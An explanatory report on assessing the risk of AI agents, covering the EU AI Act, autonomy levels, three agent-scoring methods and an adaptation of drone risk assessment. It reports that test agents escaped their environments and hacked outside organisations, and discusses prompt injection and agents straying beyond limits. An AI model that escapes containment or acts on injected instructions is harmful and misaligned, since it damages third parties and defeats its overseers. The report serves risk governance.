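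The code also calls for realistic tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), evaluations must match the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Providers can do this by adapting the scaffold, tools and instructions. The experiments on web agents show why this is useful.

However, a developer can test only general kinds of setting, not each customer's systems. An evaluation under the code includes more context than a test of the bare model, but much less than SORA requires for a single flight. The gap remains for the payment agent because the code covers systemic risks to the EU and the high-risk rules probably do not cover the agent's job.

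### What applies now

The Act takes effect in stages:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as detecting employees' emotions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the rules on models, and most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit |
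| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Commission can now demand information from model providers, evaluate their models and restrict sales. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation.

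The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

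For about another year, the software company in the hiring example has none of the high-risk duties in the table. It must still obey the bans, and applicants who deal with the agent directly must be told that it is an AI. The Act's rules for models are already in force, but its closest equivalent to an operation-centric assessment does not apply yet.

### The dispute over tests inside a laboratory

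In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and hacked outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The Commission's response depends partly on whether the Act covers such tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act regulates only models on the EU market and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach that market.

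Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers conclude the exemption puts the tests beyond the Act's reach. However, the Institute for Law & AI notes that some legal writers think a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement has to wait until its release. The Code of Practice also covers risks during development. And since the Act requires providers to test their models, it would be odd if they had no duty to run dangerous tests safely.

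The exemption seems strongest for a model that its developer never plans to sell. One of the OpenAI models involved was never meant for sale, but another went on public sale while the incident was under way. The Institute argues that the released model's involvement could bring the incident within the Act, and that a report would then have to cover the internal model too. Whether a model was for sale makes no practical difference to the organisations whose systems were hacked. In an operation-centric assessment, assessors would treat a cyber test with the safeguards off as a use like any other and examine what contained it.

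The duty to report serious incidents relies on a definition written for AI systems, which covers death, serious harm to health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. If "property" means only physical objects, many cyberattacks fall outside this definition. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but not an earlier incident in which its agents flooded a public software library with packages, some of which tried to steal passwords.

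Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began. Both companies provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in October that the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. In them, the office also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Although the legal duties attach to the model, many of these questions are about its setting.

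The latest report, from 6 December, is *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Citing Bloomberg, it says the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment despite the research exemption. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

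### Classifying agents by autonomy

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes sorting agents into five levels based on how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and what they can access. The levels range from agents that do a simple, narrow task under close supervision (level 1) to agents that pursue open-ended goals with little human involvement (level 5). The brief argues that capability categories leave out how people use and control a system, and that use categories fit poorly with agents that do many kinds of work.

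The brief is mainly about who should be held responsible when an agent causes harm. It borrows from the UK's automated vehicles law, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer when the car drives itself. Users would generally be responsible for agents at levels 1 to 3, and developers would take on more responsibility at levels 4 and 5. Interface does not want to excuse users completely, since that could encourage them to deploy very autonomous agents carelessly.

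Autonomy levels would draw attention to the payment agent, which the Act's high-risk list probably misses. But they would give a low rating to the closely supervised summariser that ranks job applicants, even though its rankings could be biased. An autonomy level shows how much control people have over an agent, but not how much harm it could do in its job. Autonomy levels would therefore work better as an addition to the Act's categories than as a replacement. The Commission can already consider a model's autonomy when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk, but the high-risk list doesn't take account of a particular agent's autonomy.

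Levels would also be hard to assign. Interface acknowledges that researchers still lack realistic tests of autonomy, because autonomy depends on an agent's tools and users as well as its abilities. It says agents at levels 3 and 4 might have controls such as human approval of financial transactions. If the engineer who approves the payment agent's changes turned off that step, the agent would move towards level 5 without any change to the model. If the engineer kept approving changes without reading them, the agent would stay at the same official level even though nobody was really in control.

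## Three published methods for scoring AI agents

The EU Act's categories and Interface's autonomy levels are too broad for a company that has built one agent and wants to know how risky that agent is in its job and which safeguards it needs. Researchers have published scoring methods for this purpose. Three of them combine their ratings in different ways, which greatly affects the final score.

In this example, an online shop uses an agent to answer customers' messages. The agent looks up orders in the shop's database and issues refunds through the shop's own billing system. Under its instructions, it can refund up to $200 by itself but must ask an employee about anything larger. It keeps each conversation in memory until the case closes. This agent's ratings are invented to illustrate how the methods work, so they aren't evidence of how risky such agents are.

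### GovTech: one risk at a time

GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* went online in July 2025. GovTech is the Singapore government's technology agency, and it wrote the framework for organisations that have to approve many different agents. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, sort the sources of risk into three groups:

- Components are the parts of a single agent: its model, tools, instructions and memory.
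- Design covers how several agents work together, which permissions each one has, and how well people can monitor them.
- Capabilities are the actions a system can take by itself, such as running code, searching the web or paying someone.

"Capability" means something different here than in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. A system has the "business transactions" capability if it can make payments, however strong its model is.

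Each entry in GovTech's risk register combines one of these sources with a type of failure and a resulting harm. The failure may be a mistake by the agent, manipulation by an attacker or a tool malfunction. The draft register in the paper contains 46 risks and 88 safeguards, which GovTech calls controls. Assessors rate each applicable risk on separate 1-to-5 scales for impact and likelihood, then set aside those below the organisation's cut-off. Developers adopt or adapt the recommended controls for the rest.

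GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* works through a real system that checks facts. It consists of six agents, which plan the work, break a text into claims, choose the claims worth checking, search the web, search an internal database and weigh the evidence. GovTech lists 35 risks for this system and scores each one:

score = impact × likelihood

The cut-off is 3 × 3 = 9, and only risks with a higher score remain. There are six of them:

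| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious websites contain instructions for the agent | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Tools pass on input that nobody has checked | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| The agent relies on poor websites | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| The model is easy to manipulate | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| The agent makes up facts | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Malicious files or data contain instructions for the agent | 4 | 4 | 16 |

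For this system, the other 29 risks all score 6 or less, so any cut-off from 6 to 15 would have kept the same six. But four of those six involve prompt injection, so the list is less varied than it looks.

The ratings depend heavily on deployment context. GovTech gives the risk of deleting database tables or files the lowest possible score, 1 × 1, because the fact-checker can only read them. Khoo and colleagues rate the same risk 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood in a hypothetical agent that builds web apps. That agent can change files, but the impact is no higher than 3 because it can do so only in a test environment.

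GovTech then chooses controls for the six risks. For example, the fact-checker should screen what it reads for hidden instructions, prefer well-known publishers and check some claims against more than one source. The developers describe the residual risk in words. They think sophisticated prompt injection could still get through, an early false claim could spread through later checks, and the system could misjudge sources on specialised subjects. They plan to start with small pilots in which experts check the answers. Because GovTech does not score the risks again after adding the controls, the assessment doesn't show how much the controls reduced them.

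### Singapore's deployment factors

GovTech leaves it to assessors to decide whether a risk deserves a 2 or a 4. IMDA's governance framework can help with this because it lists what should push each rating up:

| Raises impact | Raises likelihood |
|---|---|
| A job with little tolerance for error | More autonomy |
| Access to sensitive data | A more complex task |
| Access to external systems | Exposure to external systems |
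| Power to change data, or a wide range of actions | An agent that an outside party provides or operates |
| Actions that are hard to reverse | A more complex system, for example with several agents |

IMDA refers readers to GovTech's framework for a fuller list of controls, so the two documents fit together reasonably well. However, IMDA doesn't weight the factors or give a formula for turning them into a rating. The refund agent can see personal data and move money, which suggests a high impact, and it reads messages from strangers, which suggests a high likelihood of manipulation. Two careful assessors could agree on these points and still choose different numbers.

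Here is one possible set of ratings for six of the refund agent's risks, all from GovTech's register. The last two columns apply different cut-offs. GovTech's fact-checking example uses a cut-off for impact multiplied by likelihood, while Khoo and colleagues set a separate minimum for each, both 3 in their app-building example.

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Product | Product above 9 | Both at least 3 |
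|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message or file contains hidden instructions | 4 | 4 | 16 | Keep | Keep |
| The agent makes a payment it has no authority to make | 3 | 4 | 12 | Keep | Keep |
| The agent reveals personal data | 4 | 3 | 12 | Keep | Keep |
| The agent's payment credentials leak | 5 | 2 | 10 | Keep | Drop |
| The agent makes promises the shop cannot keep | 3 | 3 | 9 | Drop | Keep |
| Customers think the agent is a person | 2 | 2 | 4 | Drop | Drop |

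Both rules keep four risks, but the two sets differ. Under the minimums that Khoo and colleagues use in their other example, a research assistant, likelihood must be at least 4 and only the first two risks remain. Readers therefore learn little about an agent from the number of risks on the final list unless they also know the cut-off.

One recommended control for payments is to have the agent only propose a transaction while separate software carries it out. If the shop moved the $200 limit from the agent's instructions into that software, an assessor could reasonably lower the likelihood of an unauthorised payment from 4 to 2. The product would then fall to 6, and the risk would drop off the list. But a customer could still trick the agent into paying any number of refunds below $200. Those payments would be within the agent's authority, so the shop would have to cover them under another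 entry, such as hidden instructions.

### TrustX: the highest rating decides

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, by Liu, Saxena and Asthana of the Responsible AI Institute (2026), puts each agent into one of three risk tiers. The method is unrelated to GovTech's, which is also abbreviated ARC.

Assessors first establish whether the system is an agent. A system has minimal agency if it has a goal and can perceive and act on its environment. It is fully agentic if it also works in repeated cycles, adapts to feedback and has a defined stopping point. The refund agent meets all six conditions, since it works through a complaint step by step, responds to the customer's replies and stops when the case closes. This classification helps a company understand what it has built but does not affect the tier.

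Next, assessors choose an autonomy level from 1, where a person directs every action, to 5, where a person can only watch. The refund agent is at level 4 because it needs approval only in specified cases. Finally, they rate the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

| Dimension | What scores 1 | What scores 3 | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person takes part in every action | No real-time oversight | 2 |
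| Decision scope | Decisions about one task | Decisions for the whole enterprise | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 2 |
| Action authority | Reading or advising only | Full authority to execute transactions | 3 |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | The whole enterprise, or public-facing | 3 |
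| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible actions | Irreversible or cascading actions | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or highly valuable data | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | No build-up of data | Build-up across sessions, or inferences from it | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external routes | 2 |

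The refund agent's ratings total 23, and their average is 23 / 12 = 1.92. The agent goes into Tier 3, the highest, because one rating of 3 is enough. Autonomy level 5 alone would also put it there. An agent is in Tier 2 if its highest rating is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and in Tier 1 if every rating is 1 and its average is below 1.5. Autonomy levels 3 and 4 can raise an agent from Tier 1 to Tier 2 in borderline cases.

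Under these rules, the average never changes the result, although Liu and colleagues say it helps to separate low risk from medium risk. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one rating of 2 or 3, which already rules out Tier 1. The tier therefore depends only on the highest rating and the adjustment for autonomy.

This makes the method very cautious. Of the 3¹² = 531,441 possible sets of ratings, only one leads to Tier 1 and 4,095 lead to Tier 2, so more than 99% lead to Tier 3. Real agents are not spread evenly over these combinations, but none of the paper's seven example profiles is in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer is in Tier 2, because it has some memory and sees confidential code.

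An agent's tier determines its controls. Tier 1 agents need documentation and logs, for example, and Tier 2 agents need closer monitoring and a way to shut them down. For Tier 3, Liu and colleagues recommend controls such as outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and sometimes board approval. They expect critics to find this too restrictive, and reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

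The refund agent fits two of the agent types that Liu and colleagues describe, so their examples don't settle which tier it belongs in. They list customer-service agents that resolve tickets independently as "autonomous agents", whose typical profile is in Tier 3, and agents that handle payments and claims as "transaction agents", whose typical profile is in Tier 2. The transaction profile is also hard to reconcile with the rubric, because it has a 1 for action authority, the rating for agents that only read or advise. Under the rubric's definitions, an agent that executes payments should probably get a 3.

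The method also gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member. This rule would miss some problems that arise between agents. IMDA describes a customer-support agent that offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent that blocks refunds above a certain amount. If both were in Tier 2, the pair would be too, even if one promised customers refunds that the other then blocked. Liu and colleagues plan to cover multi-agent systems properly in a later version.

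### AURA: a score for every action

*AURA* (Agent Autonomy Risk Assessment) scores single actions instead of whole agents (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025). Its two developers are at the University of Exeter.

An assessor, which may be a person or a language model, identifies the dimensions along which an action could cause harm, such as privacy. The assessor also notes the relevant features of the situation, which the paper calls contexts. Each pair of a dimension d and a context c gets a risk score s between 0 and 1. The total risk, called gamma, is

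γ = Σ_d u_d × (Σ_c p_c|d × s_c,d)

Here u_d is the weight of a dimension and p_c|d is the weight of a context within that dimension. The context weights in each dimension add up to 1. Dividing by the sum of the dimension weights puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100:

normalised score = 100 × γ / Σ_d u_d

Suppose a customer says that a parcel never arrived, and the agent is about to refund $150. One dimension is the risk that the customer is manipulating the agent. The customer has not proved who they are, which scores 1.0 and has a context weight of 0.75. The message also came at night, when no employee is on duty, which scores 0.6 and has a weight of 0.25. The score for this dimension is

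0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9

Suppose the refund's scores on the other dimensions are 0.6 for difficulty of reversal, 0.4 for lack of human oversight, 0.2 each for privacy and fairness, and 0.1 for transparency. With equal weights, its overall score is 100 × 2.4 / 6 = 40.

Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest sample score bands. Below 30 the agent may proceed, from 30 to 60 it needs some mitigation, and at 60 or above a person has to decide. If the refund agent scored 40, it might have to confirm the customer's identity before paying. In the paper's own example, an agent about to create an account on an untrusted website scores 58, so it pauses to confirm which email address to use and to verify the user.

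A company can use AURA before deployment through a web page, with people reviewing each step. In the autonomous mode, the agent runs the assessment itself before it acts:

1. A language model works out the context of the proposed action.
2. The software searches its memory for similar actions. If it finds an exact match, it reuses the old score and mitigations. For a near match, it recalculates only the parts that differ.
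3. If nothing matches, a language model or a person scores the action from scratch.
4. The software selects a mitigation, such as a warning, a block, a check by another agent or a referral to an employee.
5. It stores the result, which people can later inspect, change or delete.

The memory saves time and money, and lets the agent learn the user's preferences. If a user regularly approves account sign-ups, the agent may start to complete low-risk ones without asking. For refunds, the memory could be a weakness, because a fraudster who copied the wording of earlier, genuine complaints might benefit from their low scores.

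A more basic problem with self-assessment is that the language model scoring a refund may read the same message an attacker wrote to manipulate the agent, so one attack could mislead both. Satta Chiris and Mishra accept that language models alone cannot assess risk reliably in most contexts, which is why they include people in the process. But AURA involves them mainly when it detects uncertainty or high risk. If the model confidently gives a dangerous refund a low score, nobody may review it.

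Scoring actions separately can also hide losses that add up. If the agent paid 300 fraudulent refunds of $150 in one night, the shop would lose $45,000, but each refund might still score 40. The shop would need a daily limit as well.

### Why the results differ

| | GovTech | TrustX | AURA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What assessors score | Each risk separately | The whole agent | One action in its context |
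| How they combine ratings | Multiplication, or two minimums | The highest rating | A weighted average |
| Result for the refund agent | Four risks that need controls | Tier 3 of 3 | 40 out of 100 |
| What the shop does next | Chooses controls for each risk | Applies the strictest set of controls | Checks the customer's identity, for example |

The scores differ partly because TrustX's Tier 3 reflects the most dangerous things the refund agent can do, while AURA's 40 describes a single $150 refund. A $5,000 refund to the same customer would presumably score higher in AURA, and a question about opening hours would score close to zero. All three fall under Tier 3 in TrustX, so the shop would apply the strictest controls to an agent that mostly answers harmless questions.

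The methods disagree about which facts matter. GovTech's register includes false promises to customers, but TrustX has no dimension for whether an agent tells the truth. AURA's developers drew its core dimensions from a comparison of 11 governance frameworks. They found accountability in all 11, and privacy and human oversight in nine. This shows that many institutions care about these principles, but not how much each contributes to harm. A shop that used only the core dimensions could assess transparency and fairness in detail but barely cover theft.

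The model itself plays a small part in these methods. None of TrustX's twelve dimensions measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave, so replacing the refund agent's model with a much stronger or less reliable one would not change any rating. Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess an agent when its capabilities change, but the new assessment would have no place to record the difference. GovTech's register covers poor alignment and insufficient ability. It treats a weak model as a risk because weak models make more mistakes and are easier to manipulate, but it has no entry for a model that is too capable.

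None of the three methods gives graded credit for well-proven safeguards. SORA does so by taking the lower of a safeguard's integrity and assurance. In TrustX, human supervision can lower the autonomy rating, but applying the controls that follow from a Tier 3 rating doesn't move the agent down to Tier 2. GovTech's assessors can consider an existing safeguard when they rate likelihood, but the method sets no fixed standard of proof. The shop could therefore lower its score by describing a fraud filter it has never tested.

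Dayos, an automation company that IMDA uses as a case study, took a simpler approach that doesn't require a detailed calculation for every action. It scored each type of IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not touch the riskiest 10%, such as security changes. The same approach would suit the shop well, which could automate small refunds, require approval for larger ones, and keep the agent away from customers' bank details.

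### Multiplying, weighting and averaging

Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning they rank risks without showing how far apart they are. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. GovTech's impact scale runs from "minimal" to "catastrophic", and multiplying these ratings treats a catastrophic impact as only five times as bad as a minimal one.

Suppose instead that each grade is ten times the one below. An impact of 3 means a loss of $10,000 and an impact of 5 means $1 million. A likelihood of 2 means one chance in 1,000 per year and a likelihood of 4 means one in ten. Two of the refund agent's risks then have the same expected loss:

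- Leaked payment credentials (impact 5, likelihood 2): $1,000,000 × 0.001 = $1,000 a year, with a product of 10.
- An unauthorised payment (impact 3, likelihood 4): $10,000 × 0.1 = $1,000 a year, with a product of 12.

On scales like these, assessors should add the ratings, because

expected loss ∝ 10^(impact + likelihood)

Each risk's two ratings add up to 7. For a given sum, the product of two ratings is greatest when they are equal, so multiplication scores moderate risks higher than rare disasters. A risk rated 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood scores 5, while one rated 3 for both scores 9, even though their expected losses are the same here. GovTech does not say what losses or probabilities its ratings stand for, so nobody can tell how large this distortion is in practice.

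Setting separate minimums for likelihood and impact avoids multiplying the two scores, but can be worse at catching rare disasters. With a minimum likelihood of 3, the leaked credentials drop off the list however much damage they could do. An organisation could easily fix this by listing every risk with an impact of 5, whatever its likelihood.

AURA's scores between 0 and 1 look more precise, but they depend heavily on the weights. If the shop considers manipulation six times as important as each of the other dimensions, the $150 refund scores

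100 × (6 × 0.9 + 1.5) / 11 = 63

and a person has to decide. If the shop goes back to equal weights and adds six harmless dimensions that each score 0.1, the result is

100 × (2.4 + 0.6) / 12 = 25

and the agent can pay without any check. The chance that the customer is manipulating it has not changed. Equal weights are therefore not neutral, because the result depends on how many dimensions somebody thought of.

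Satta Chiris and Mishra also suggest weighting universal dimensions at 50%, industry-specific dimensions at 40% and action-specific risks at 10%. For refunds, fraud might well fall into the last group. Even the worst fraud score would then add only 10 points out of 100, so a plainly fraudulent refund could go through if everything else looked fine.

AURA has a partial remedy for averaging. It also calculates how unevenly the risk is spread, with a concentration measure based on the weighted standard deviation σ:

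concentration = 200 × σ

This measure runs from 0 to 100. The refund scores 57 with the original six dimensions and 50 with all twelve, which suggests that it carries a serious risk despite its low average. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review of the outliers in such cases. But they don't say what level of concentration should trigger one, and their sample bands use only the average. An additional rule, such as sending an employee any refund that scores above 0.8 on at least one dimension, would be easier to apply.

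TrustX avoids this problem by taking the highest rating, but that discards the other ratings. An agent with one 3 and an agent with twelve 3s are both in Tier 3, so a company with 40 agents in that tier cannot tell which to examine first. The averages don't rank them reliably either. In the paper's examples, physical agents such as surgical robots and self-driving cars have four ratings of 3 and an average of 1.92, while agents that call outside software have only two ratings of 3 but a higher average of 2.08.

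### Would two assessors agree?

None of the three papers reports a test in which different people scored the same agents. Liu and colleagues name subjectivity as a main limitation of TrustX, and it could easily change the refund agent's tier. A second assessor might give the agent a 2 for action authority, because of the $200 limit, and a 1 for blast radius, because each refund affects one customer. The total would fall from 23 to 20, and the agent would move from Tier 3 to Tier 2. Both readings of the rubric are defensible, and the second assessor would have a motive to choose the lower scores if the strictest controls were expensive.

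Khoo and colleagues' research assistant example shows how hard it is to be consistent even within one paper. The main text lists ten risks that need controls, including two whose numbers do not exist in the 46-item register. The detailed ratings in the appendix lead to a different list, and only three risks are on both. The appendix also rates the inability to trace the agent's decisions twice, with an impact of 1 the first time and 2 the second, though neither rating is high enough to require controls. These discrepancies may be editing mistakes, but an organisation that followed the main text would choose different safeguards from one that followed the appendix.

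A proper test would have to allow for chance. If two assessors each put 70% of agents in Tier 3 and 30% in Tier 2, they would agree on 58% of agents even if they assigned the tiers at random (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). Agreement on 80% would therefore be less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, would be

(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Since TrustX puts so many agents in its top tier, high raw agreement would be easy to achieve and would prove little.

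### Evidence from real incidents

None of the three papers reports checking its scores against real incidents, though all three use incidents in other ways. Khoo and colleagues say that a real example or an academic study supports each risk in the register. When rating one of these risks, they cite a coding tool that deleted a company's database. This is good evidence that the risk exists, but it does not show that a likelihood score of 4 is right. In their comparison of frameworks, they describe the evidence for their own as worked examples, with "no empirical evaluation yet".

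Liu and colleagues based 20 extra risk factors for coding assistants on disclosed attacks and vulnerabilities. These factors affect which controls the method recommends, but not the tier. The scores for all seven types of agent are illustrative. Satta Chiris and Mishra cite several incidents as reasons for building AURA. Their software has a command for testing it against labelled data, but the paper gives no results from such a test. The list of AURA's "observed value" in the sign-up example contains no measurements.

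To check a method, researchers could collect agents that caused harm and similar agents that did not, and have assessors score both groups using only what the deployers knew beforehand. If the method is useful, the agents that caused harm would score clearly higher. Companies seldom publish the permissions and safeguards of agents that work well, so the comparison group would be hard to assemble.

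A company could start with its own records. Every two weeks, a reviewer at Dayos examines a sample of the fully automated tickets, along with the agent's reasoning and stated confidence. Over time, these audits could show whether tickets in the lowest tier cause the least trouble. IMDA reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year on software licences, but it doesn't report how often the agent made a mistake.

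## The drone method applied to a software agent

SORA gives credit for a safeguard only to the extent that evidence supports it, which none of the three scoring methods for agents does. There seems to be no published version of SORA for AI agents. AURA, by Satta Chiris and Mishra, is one of the closest methods, since it scores an agent's action in its context. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) describes a language model that helps people prepare SORA assessments for drones, rather than applying SORA to AI agents.

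The following assessment of the payment agent, which edits the code that charges a company's customers, is therefore an illustration, not an established method. The euro amounts and failure rates are invented. ICAO's warning against using SORA for anything except uncrewed aircraft applies here, and the illustration also departs from SORA by measuring harm in euros instead of deaths.

### Stating where the agent may work

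Like drone operators, engineers who build self-driving cars start by stating the conditions in which the system may run, which they call its operational design domain. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow, so its domain might include only highways in clear weather.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using these domains for AI in general. Most auditors were examining general properties of a system without defining its use. Khlaaf considered this unworkable for general-purpose models, which have too many possible applications, and wanted a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The proposed domain description covers the application, the people involved, how harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. It also specifies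 the role of any "human in the loop", such as correcting the system or being accountable for it.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the idea to agents built on language models. They separate whether an agent may act at all from how freely it may act. Inside its domain, the agent has an "autonomy envelope":

envelope = (L, Π, H)

L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is the longest time the agent may run before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a robot in a care home has to visit three rooms. Software blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way but lets the robot use a dim corridor at reduced speed, although the robot is equally able to enter both.

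The company with the payment agent could write its domain and envelope like this:

- The agent works only on billing code, and only for currencies and payment types that its tests cover.
- It runs only when there is a backup from the same day and an engineer is on duty, and never during the month-end payment run.
- It may read, edit and test code, but it may only propose a release.
- It stops for a check after 30 minutes.

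If the backup fails, the agent is outside its domain and has to stop, even though the model and the tools work as well as before. Software separate from the agent should enforce the stop, since an agent that misreads its instructions may also misread its limits.

The company could approve a type of job instead of assessing every task separately, as long as somebody checks that each task fits the type. JARUS similarly recommends that authorities consider a single approval for many locations if the drone operator has shown that it can draw the boundaries correctly each time.

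### How much the user takes part

For L, the company could use the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The levels depend only on the user's role:

| Level | User's role | Example with the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The engineer plans and writes the change, and asks the agent for suggestions |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the engineer can take over any part |
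| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs a consequential action approved |
| 5 | Observer | The agent releases changes itself, and the engineer can only read the log or switch it off |

The essay treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from an agent's ability and surroundings. A very capable agent can work at level 1, and a simple one that does sums in the background can work at level 5. The level is therefore not a risk score, but it is a useful part of the description because the company can record the agent's access separately. Interface's levels combine autonomy and access.

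The essay also proposes autonomy certificates. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer added a tool that could change a database, the agent would need a new certificate. Aviation authorities approve drone operations in much the same way.

The proposed test for these certificates is less convincing. The evaluator starts by giving the agent no help and adds more until it completes its tasks. An agent that succeeds alone counts as level 5. This measures how much help the agent needs, but a company may want an engineer to approve payment changes even when the agent could manage without one. The essay also leaves open how to stop approvers from agreeing to everything without reading it.

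### Translating the parts

With the job described, most parts of SORA have a rough equivalent:

| In SORA | For the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Flight geography | The billing code, its tests and the tools the job needs |
| Contingency volume | A shared test server, where software can stop the agent and undo a stray change |
| Ground risk buffer | A release queue that holds a bad change before it reaches customers |
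| Adjacent area | Everything else the agent could reach with passwords and connections it has or could find |
| People below | Customers and others who would lose money |
| Drone's size and top speed | How much one action can change, and how many actions the agent can take before anyone reacts |
| Parachute | Rollback, which restores the previous version |
| Remote pilot | The engineer who reviews changes |
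| Crewed aircraft | Other agents and programs that write to the same system |
| Operator | The company |
| Designer | The developers of the model and the scaffold |
| Loss of control of the operation | The agent makes a harmful change, even if somebody later catches it |

The adjacent area is the part of the method that fits a software agent worst. JARUS can end it 35 km from the flight because a drone can fly only so far, but in a computer network one password can lead to another. Averaging over the area, as SORA does, also stops making sense, because an agent does not stray at random as a drone does. If the payment agent could reach 1,000 other systems, of which 999 were harmless and one was a customer database where a failure would cost €1 million, the average would be €1,000 per system. But an agent that is looking for a way to finish its task, or is being steered by an attacker, may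 go straight to the database, so the company should use the highest value instead of the average.

A reviewer's job also differs from a pilot's because the pilot watches the drone as it moves, while the reviewer usually sees a finished change and may rely on the agent's own description of it. In SORA, a pilot who brings back a straying drone prevents a loss of control. In the illustration, a failure is counted earlier, when the agent makes the harmful change, so a good reviewer reduces the expected harm per failure. The company can use either method, but it must not credit the reviewer with both preventing a failure and reducing its harm.

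SORA's safety objectives are easier to translate, because many of them concern how an organisation works. The last two columns give the robustness that JARUS requires at two of its six grades:

| Objective for drones | Equivalent for the payment agent | SAIL II | SAIL V |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone's configuration is as approved | The model version, instructions and permissions are the ones the company assessed | Low | High |
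| External services are adequate | The model provider's service is reliable, and the agent stops safely if it goes down | Low | High |
| The crew is fit to operate | Reviewers have the time and attention to read each change | Low | High |
| The drone has automatic protection against human error | Software rejects instructions that exceed the agent's limits | Not required | High |
| The controls suit the mission | Reviewers can see what a change would do to customers' bills | Low | Medium |
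| The crew keeps to defined environmental conditions | The agent runs only inside its operational design domain | Low | High |

Some of the evidence has to come from the developer. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) proposes two rounds of testing that could divide the work sensibly. The developer could run the first, which looks for severe problems in the model's behaviour, whatever its use. The company would have to arrange the second, which tests the finished application with some knowledge of its rules, users and business, to find out which of those problems create a real risk there.

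### Three settings, one model

The company can now work out how reliable the agent has to be:

permitted failure rate = target harm rate ÷ expected harm per failure

Let the target be €0.10 of expected harm per hour of work. In the first setting, the agent works on an isolated copy of the payment system that contains no real customer data. If it fails, an engineer restores the copy at a cost of €10. The agent may therefore fail at a rate of

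0.10 / 10 = 0.01 per hour

or once in 100 hours. In the third setting, the agent writes directly to the live system, and a failure costs €1 million. It may fail only once in 10 million hours.

In the second setting, an engineer reviews each change before it goes live, and the company can roll it back. If the engineer misses one harmful change in ten, and a quick rollback prevents 90% of the loss from those, the expected harm per failure is

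€1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = €10,000

and the agent may fail once in 100,000 hours.

| | Isolated copy | Reviewed changes | Direct writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per failure | €10 | €10,000 | €1 million |
| Permitted failures | One in 100 hours | One in 100,000 hours | One in 10 million hours |
| SAIL with the same rate | II | V | None |

The last row uses the relationship in *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, where each SAIL allows a tenth as many losses of control as the one below. Direct writes would need a seventh SAIL, but the scale stops at six. A drone operator in that position could seek certification, but the company has no equivalent procedure for its agent.

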